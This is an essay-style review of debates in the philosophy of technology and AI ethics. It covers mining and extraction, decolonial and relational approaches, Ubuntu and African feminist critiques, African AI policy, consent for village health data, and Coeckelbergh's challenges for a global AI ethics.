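Jeroen Hopster, a philosopher at Utrecht University, agreed that there is a blind spot. In *Vertical Technologies and Relational Values* (2025), he pointed out that the handbook *Philosophy of Technology after the Empirical Turn* contains almost nothing on the environment. Philosophers have also written very little on the ethics of mining, although people have mined for tens of thousands of years.

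Hopster objects that the empirical turn is not the whole field. Van Wynsberghe's work on sustainable AI and Kate Crawford's 2021 book *Atlas of AI*, which traces AI's supply chains and the labour behind it, deal with the material side of technology. Recent handbooks usually have at least one chapter on the environment. These examples suggest that philosophers have neglected extraction but not ignored it entirely.

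Hopster then proposes a different remedy, beginning with what philosophers should study. In his view, Vandemeulebroucke, Pelger and Bolte still start from the device, even though they add its history. He would start from socio-technical systems, which are technologies with the institutions and practices around them. He borrows a model from Haroon Sheikh, who divides digital technology into seven layers: resources, chips, networks, the cloud, intelligence, applications and connected devices. Because resources are a separate layer, anyone who uses the model has to consider mining.

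Hopster also wants to draw on traditions closer to academic philosophy. He has a hunch that few philosophers of technology will adopt terms as unfamiliar to them as *whakapapa*. He suggests "relational values", a concept promoted by IPBES, the intergovernmental body on biodiversity. A landscape has relational value when the people who live there have built their identity around it, so that no other landscape could replace it. This differs from valuing the land for what it produces, and from saying it has value whether or not anyone cares about it. Indigenous philosophies, including Māori thought, helped shape the concept.

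Vandemeulebroucke and Bolte, whom PhilPeople lists among the authors, replied in 2026 with *Non-extractivist Technology and Non-Extractivist Thought*. The reply opens with the shared diagnosis but words it more cautiously. The 2025 abstract blamed "the philosophy of technology" for the blind spot, whereas the reply, according to PhilPeople's summary, attributes it to the empirical turn and "perhaps even large parts of the philosophy of technology". The two sides therefore disagree little about how widespread the problem is, but they disagree about whether the remedy should start from devices or systems and how far it should rely on Māori concepts.

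The two positions on devices and systems are closer than Hopster's call for a "more radical" break suggests. A world object with three global networks is already much like a system, and Bolte, Vandemeulebroucke and van Wynsberghe had made part of Hopster's case in 2022, when they objected to judging AI one system at a time. As they granted then, starting from the device still makes it easier to see who must act, but starting from the system brings in causes that can't be seen by examining a single server, such as the growth of the cloud industry. However, Sheikh designed the seven layers for studying geopolitics, and a government could use them simply to secure more lithium, so an ethical critique that uses them needs a separate account of what is wrong with extraction.

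Hopster says that relational values capture something close to *whakapapa* and *kaitiakitanga* together, and that a very similar view of reality lies behind them. But relational value, as he explains it, is a reason why people care about a place, while *whakapapa* is also an account of what things are and how they are related. A philosopher could accept that a landscape matters to the people who live there and still treat a server as a separate object with no ties to that landscape. Relational value, the more familiar concept, would then be easier to adopt partly because it required less change.

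Keeping the Māori terms is also risky. If European philosophers take a community's concepts for their own debates without involving its members in the work, they come close to the practice they criticise. Using the concepts responsibly would require giving Māori scholars a say in what the concepts mean and where they apply.

Hopster's further suggestion, to use work on environmental justice and climate reparations, does not depend on settling this. Both bodies of work draw on the experience of communities that extraction has harmed, and a theory of reparations deals with who owes what to whom. The five levels provide no answer to that question. Their historical level mostly concerns future generations, but a community beside an abandoned mine may already have a claim for damage done decades ago.

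## Decolonial, African and relational proposals for AI ethics, 2020 to 2026

Vandemeulebroucke turned to Māori philosophy in 2025 for a remedy for extraction. Other writers had been using non-Western thought in AI ethics for several years. Most of them began with a different complaint, about whose values and knowledge the field relies on. Many call their work decolonial because they want to expose coloniality in AI and make room for several kinds of value and knowledge.

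### Three tactics and a relational alternative

Mohamed, Png and Isaac (2020) set out an early programme in *Decolonial AI*. Two of them worked at the AI company DeepMind and the third at Oxford. They complained that early guidelines, such as the Asilomar principles of 2017, concentrated on autonomous weapons and the safety of very advanced AI, and did not address whose values they represented. One of their examples is a program that American health systems used to select patients for extra care. It predicted need from past spending on each patient, so it selected Black patients less often than white ones.

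They proposed three tactics. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute describes "critical technical practice" as a middle ground between developing algorithms and questioning assumptions. In the health example, the developers would have asked whether spending was a fair measure of need. "Reverse tutelage" means that researchers learn from the people their systems affect. According to Very Good Science's *Decolonial AI* (2024), the "renewal of affective and political communities" involves replacing benevolence with solidarity, so that communities become strong enough to shape AI themselves.

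Critical practice and reverse tutelage leave most decisions with researchers, so both depend on researchers wanting to change. The renewal of communities would shift some power away from researchers, but it is more an aim than a procedure. Mohamed and colleagues also use the history of colonial rule to explain who holds power now, though they warn against reducing that history to "the West and the rest". Vandemeulebroucke's historical level, by contrast, is mainly about future generations.

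The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane published *Algorithmic Injustice* in 2021. According to *Five views on the foundations of data science*, Birhane objects that developers who try to "fix" bias assume there is one correct pattern to find. The makers of the health program might switch to a better measure of illness and consider the problem solved. Under Birhane's approach, they would also have to ask why the patients had received unequal care, and they should involve others in answering that question.

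Birhane's alternative is a relational ethics, which starts from communities and their well-being, and from the idea that each person's identity depends on other people. Kwak and Stefflbauer, in *Analytic Relationality and the Relational Ethics of the Global South*, compare it with theories of accountability from Europe and North America. In one, by Mark Bovens, a person who makes a decision owes an explanation to a forum, such as a government or a group of auditors. Kwak and Stefflbauer object that such theories presume equal standing, which people harmed by algorithms often lack.

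Kwak and Stefflbauer would still keep the older theories, because policy makers need clear definitions of words like "harm" and "responsibility". They also point out that Birhane draws on Black feminist thought and other Western sources, so relational ethics is not simply the opposite of Western ethics. The ethics of care, where Vandemeulebroucke began, is both relational and Western.

### Ubuntu and its feminist critics

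In May 2024 the University of Bonn hosted a two-day workshop on these ideas. According to the Institute for Science and Ethics' *AI Ethics from the Majority World* (2024), the organisers believed that historically dominant groups had set the ethical standards for AI. They wanted a "pluriversal" approach, which treats many traditions as sources of ethics in their own right. Van Wynsberghe gave the introduction. The nine speakers, who did not include Vandemeulebroucke, came from institutions in Ghana, South Africa, Brazil, Canada, New Zealand and elsewhere. The organisers offered a forum for discussing alternatives and left open who would choose between them.

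One talk was about Ubuntu, the southern African idea that a person is a person through other persons. On this view, people become fully human through their relationships and have a duty to actively seek harmony with others. Someone who never harmed or helped a neighbour would have respected everyone's rights but still fallen short of Ubuntu. *Beyond the Algorithm*, a 2026 paper on AI in African clinics, treats Ubuntu as a family of theories that African scholars still debate, rather than a description of what all Africans believe.

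Modestha Mensah, who spoke at the workshop on African feminism, published two articles with van Wynsberghe in 2025. Payberah's *Reading Feminist AI From the Global South* summarises *Sustainable AI Meets Feminist African Ethics* as arguing that African women bear a large share of the burden AI creates through mining, electronic waste, illness and unpaid care, so measuring only AI's emissions and waste cannot show that it is sustainable. According to Afrika Techno Policy's *Beyond a buzzword* (2025), the article describes how mines and waste sites displace or harm rural women who farm and care for families.

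Mensah and van Wynsberghe use Ubuntu to criticise this, but they also criticise Ubuntu. If women have traditionally done the caring, an appeal to communal harmony can become a reason for them to keep doing it without complaint. Akoleowo (2025) points out in *Feminist Africa* that colonial rule disrupted African moral philosophies which had themselves marginalised women. Mensah and van Wynsberghe want a version of Ubuntu that takes account of power between men and women and demands accountability and repair.

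Their other article, *Where Are the Missing Values*, applies Ubuntu to African AI policy. In this reading, nature is a living part of a chain that includes ancestors, deities and future generations, so polluting a river breaks a spiritual and moral relationship as well as a regulation. "Ethical dumping", the practice of placing waste sites or data collection in African countries because their rules are weak, also breaks this relationship. A company that legally dumped its old servers in one of these countries would still have wronged the people who live there. Afrika Techno Policy finds this argument forceful but short on detail about which institutions or policies would have to change.

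Mensah and van Wynsberghe describe much the same damage as Vandemeulebroucke does in his 2024 article. They add an African account of why it is wrong and a feminist criticism of that account.

### The search for an African AI ethics

Yilma (2025), in *Ethics of AI in Africa*, asks whether anyone could govern AI with Ubuntu. Supporters usually describe it through values such as solidarity, harmony and consensus, but these are broad, and people elsewhere hold them too. The maxim about persons is little help to a software developer deciding what to build. Ubuntu also may not represent Africa. It is mainly a southern African idea, the now popular wording of the maxim emerged only in the early 1990s, and South Africa left the term out of its present constitution.

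Yilma then looked for African ethics in official policy, reading the five national AI strategies available in English and several continental documents. Benin's strategy never used the word Ubuntu but came closest to the idea, listing concepts such as people, the planet, peace and solidarity. The Mauritian strategy used mainly Western policies as its benchmark. Egypt's 2023 charter described the country as the first Arab or African state to adhere to the AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The African Union's strategy of July 2024 mentioned Ubuntu, but only as one of the values that future guidelines should "respect".

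Yilma concludes that neither Ubuntu nor African policy yet offers a clear and workable African AI ethics, and proposes that policy makers and scholars define one as a plural set of values with rules for applying them. Ministries for digital affairs led most of the drafting of the national strategies, and Yilma suggests that teams that included ethicists would have paid more attention to ethics.

Five strategies are a small sample for 55 countries, and the restriction to English excluded those of Algeria and Senegal. The results show that the governments studied made little use of Ubuntu, but not why. Officials may have found it unhelpful, or they may have copied the OECD because its principles carried more weight abroad. In the second case, their silence about Ubuntu would result from the imbalance that critics complain about.

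The objection about vagueness is sound, but it also applies to more familiar principles. Developers can't work out what to build from "autonomy" either, and Mittelstadt had already made this complaint about AI principles in general. But medicine has spent decades turning autonomy into procedures such as the consent form, while Ubuntu has few comparable procedures for AI. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) begins to supply some by deriving design principles for trustworthy AI from Ubuntu.

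An African AI ethics can draw on more than Ubuntu. *Whose responsibility?*, a 2026 review of African scholarship, also lists *Ujamaa*, a socialist idea of cooperative economics, and *Umunna*, which centres on family and social ties. *Centering Africa as context and driver for Global Health Ethics* warns that ethicists who look only at Ubuntu miss a line of African thinkers who wrote about movement and encounters with strangers. Their work may be especially useful for AI because it crosses so many borders.

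### Who can consent for a village?

The choice between individual and relational ethics makes a practical difference for health data. Suppose a company wants to use the clinic records of a village with 900 adults to train a program that predicts kidney disease. It promises to remove all names and asks each adult for permission, and 600 agree.

Under the usual rules of consent, the company may use those 600 records. Afrika Techno Policy sets out the relational objection that data about one person also affects others. If the records show that the village has an unusually high rate of kidney disease, an insurer could raise its prices for everyone there, including the 300 who refused. Removing people's names would not prevent this, because the insurer needs only the name of the village.

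In *The Ubuntu Way*, Odero, Nderitu and Samuel (2024) argue that research ethics in Africa should take more account of such communal interests. They write that African thinkers have often based respect for persons on membership of a community, whereas Western thinkers have based it on each person's capacity for independent rational choice. Other writers propose a "data commons", in which a community jointly owns its data and decides how to use it. The communal and individual approaches can then give different answers about how data should be used.

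| Situation | Individual consent | Relational ethics |
|---|---|---|
| 600 adults agree, but the company has not asked the village as a whole | Use the 600 records | Wait until the village has agreed to terms |
| 600 adults agree, but the village assembly refuses | Use the 600 records | Use none of them |
| The assembly agrees, but one woman refuses | Leave her record out | Depends on whether the common interest can override her refusal |

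The gap is narrower than it appears in the table. Research ethics already includes a principle of justice, which an ethicist could use to demand a ban on sharing results with insurers. But the researchers would then be protecting the village, whereas relational ethics gives it a part in the decision. Vandemeulebroucke's five levels would help the ethicist notice the insurer, but they do not give the village that role either. In 2019, Vandemeulebroucke and colleagues came closer by proposing discussions in care homes, in which residents would have helped to decide about the robot.

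The woman's refusal is a harder test for relational ethics. She may have an illness that she has hidden from her husband's family, and the assembly may consist mostly of older men. Individual consent is safer here. The company could ask for both the village's agreement and each person's, which would protect her as well as the village. But the assembly could then stop a man with kidney disease from contributing his own record to research that might help him.

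### Coeckelbergh's three challenges

In *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, the University of Vienna philosopher Coeckelbergh (2025) examines why global agreement on AI is so difficult. He finds that existing guidelines give too little thought to cultural differences, to politics between states and to anything other than human beings.

To address cultural difference, the theologian Hans Küng proposed a short list of values for everybody: human dignity, human rights, solidarity and peace. But not everyone puts dignity at the centre of ethics, and people have used it to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly. Coeckelbergh is more sympathetic to the pluralism of Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro, who worked on the ethics of information technology. They want people from different cultures to find common ground through continuing dialogue instead of fixing it beforehand. That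 common ground could include human rights alongside other values.

Politics may prevent such a dialogue from starting. The United States and the European Union invoke human rights in their competition with China, while China stresses social stability. All three try to control their own data and technology. Coeckelbergh suggests starting with non-binding agreements and giving countries in the Global South money to take part. If moral appeals fail, governments might still accept a few rules out of self-interest, as people in Thomas Hobbes's political theory accept a ruler to escape constant conflict.

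The appeal to self-interest is more realistic, but it would probably produce a worse agreement for weaker communities. Such a bargain protects those who can make trouble for the others if ignored, which China and the United States can do but a family living beside a scrapyard cannot.

The remaining challenge is anthropocentrism, the belief that human beings matter most. Coeckelbergh contrasts it with Māori, Ojibwe, Inuit and other traditions that see people, animals and land as connected, and notes that New Zealand's Whanganui River is now a legal person. Some Western philosophy also questions anthropocentrism, including Martha Nussbaum's work on what animals need to flourish. Without anthropocentrism, a global ethics of AI would cover the whole planet and future generations.

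Here Coeckelbergh comes closest to Vandemeulebroucke, whose global and historical levels have the same reach. But Vandemeulebroucke's 2024 article treats pollution largely as a danger to human health, whereas Coeckelbergh wants ethicists to value nature for its own sake. That makes agreement harder in one respect, because more interests can conflict. For example, a new hospital system might save patients but require a mine that ruins a river, and someone would have to represent the river's interests.

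### Requirements of a pluralist global ethics

A pluralist global ethics would draw on several moral traditions without ranking one above the rest in advance. None of these writers offers a complete version, but the problems they run into suggest what it would need.

People affected by AI would need enough say to change the outcome. According to Yilma, six of the 24 experts who drafted UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics were from Africa, and one of them reports that a clause on interconnected societies was meant to include Ubuntu, Buddhism and Taoism. Forty-six African states endorsed the document, but Yilma finds the clause too general to guide anyone. Committee members therefore need the time and authority to turn their values into rules, as well as a seat.

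Dialogue between traditions can also end in disagreement. Coeckelbergh borrows from the American philosopher John Dewey the idea that ethics is experimental and never finished, which suggests provisional rules. The company and the village might agree to three years' access and a ban on sharing results with insurers, then review the arrangement. They could accept this for different reasons, the company because individuals had consented and the villagers because they kept joint control. Provisional rules don't help when a decision is irreversible, as with the mine and the river. In such cases the parties would have to agree beforehand on who decides.

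Dissenters within a tradition also need protection. Kwak and Stefflbauer report that people have used Ubuntu to justify patriarchal, heteronormative and nationalist practices, though both writers add that resistance to feminist ideas from former colonial powers is understandable. An outsider who asks for "the African view" may hear only from those with the most authority in their own communities. In the village, secret ballots, separate meetings for women and a personal right to refuse would reduce this risk.

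Finally, someone has to enforce the result. If the company is based in California and breaks its promise about insurers, the villagers will need a court or regulator with jurisdiction over it. Vandemeulebroucke would also involve states and transnational organisations, but does not explain how they should choose between moral traditions. African institutions have been slow to answer that question. In April 2025 a draft study for the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called for AI that reflects African values, but it left states and other "stakeholders" to identify them, as Yilma points out.

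### Relativism and human rights

Critics can object that these proposals lead to relativism, the view that right and wrong depend entirely on one's culture. A government might use AI to track a religious minority and say this preserves social harmony. If every culture may interpret values for itself, outsiders seem to have no grounds to complain.

In a worldwide qualitative study of digital ethics based on interviews, Mager, Eitenberger and colleagues (2025, *Situated ethics*) found that people in different places give different meanings to words like privacy, accountability and transparency. They want communities to help design AI and to interpret these principles locally, but within the limits of universal human rights, so that nobody can excuse abuse or discrimination as culture. A village could then treat its health records as common property, but it could not punish a woman who kept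 hers private.

This reply works only if human rights are not themselves a Western imposition. The philosopher Pak-Hang Wong, whom Coeckelbergh cites, argues that Western countries often shape the human rights agenda and that interpretations of the same right can conflict. Some cultures also give individual rights less weight than the community. If European judges always decided what privacy means, local interpretation would have little effect.

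But African states have their own human rights institutions. In a 2021 resolution, the African Commission asked governments to consider African values when regulating AI, and it listed Ubuntu together with freedom from domination and from racial discrimination. Yilma argues that including these freedoms weakens the resolution as a statement of African ethics, because people everywhere claim them. The overlap is useful as an answer to relativism, though, because it shows an African body endorsing both communal values and universal rights.

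Human rights would rule out tracking the religious minority. They give less guidance about the man whose village will not let him contribute his record, because his freedom and the village's control over shared data both have some claim to protection.
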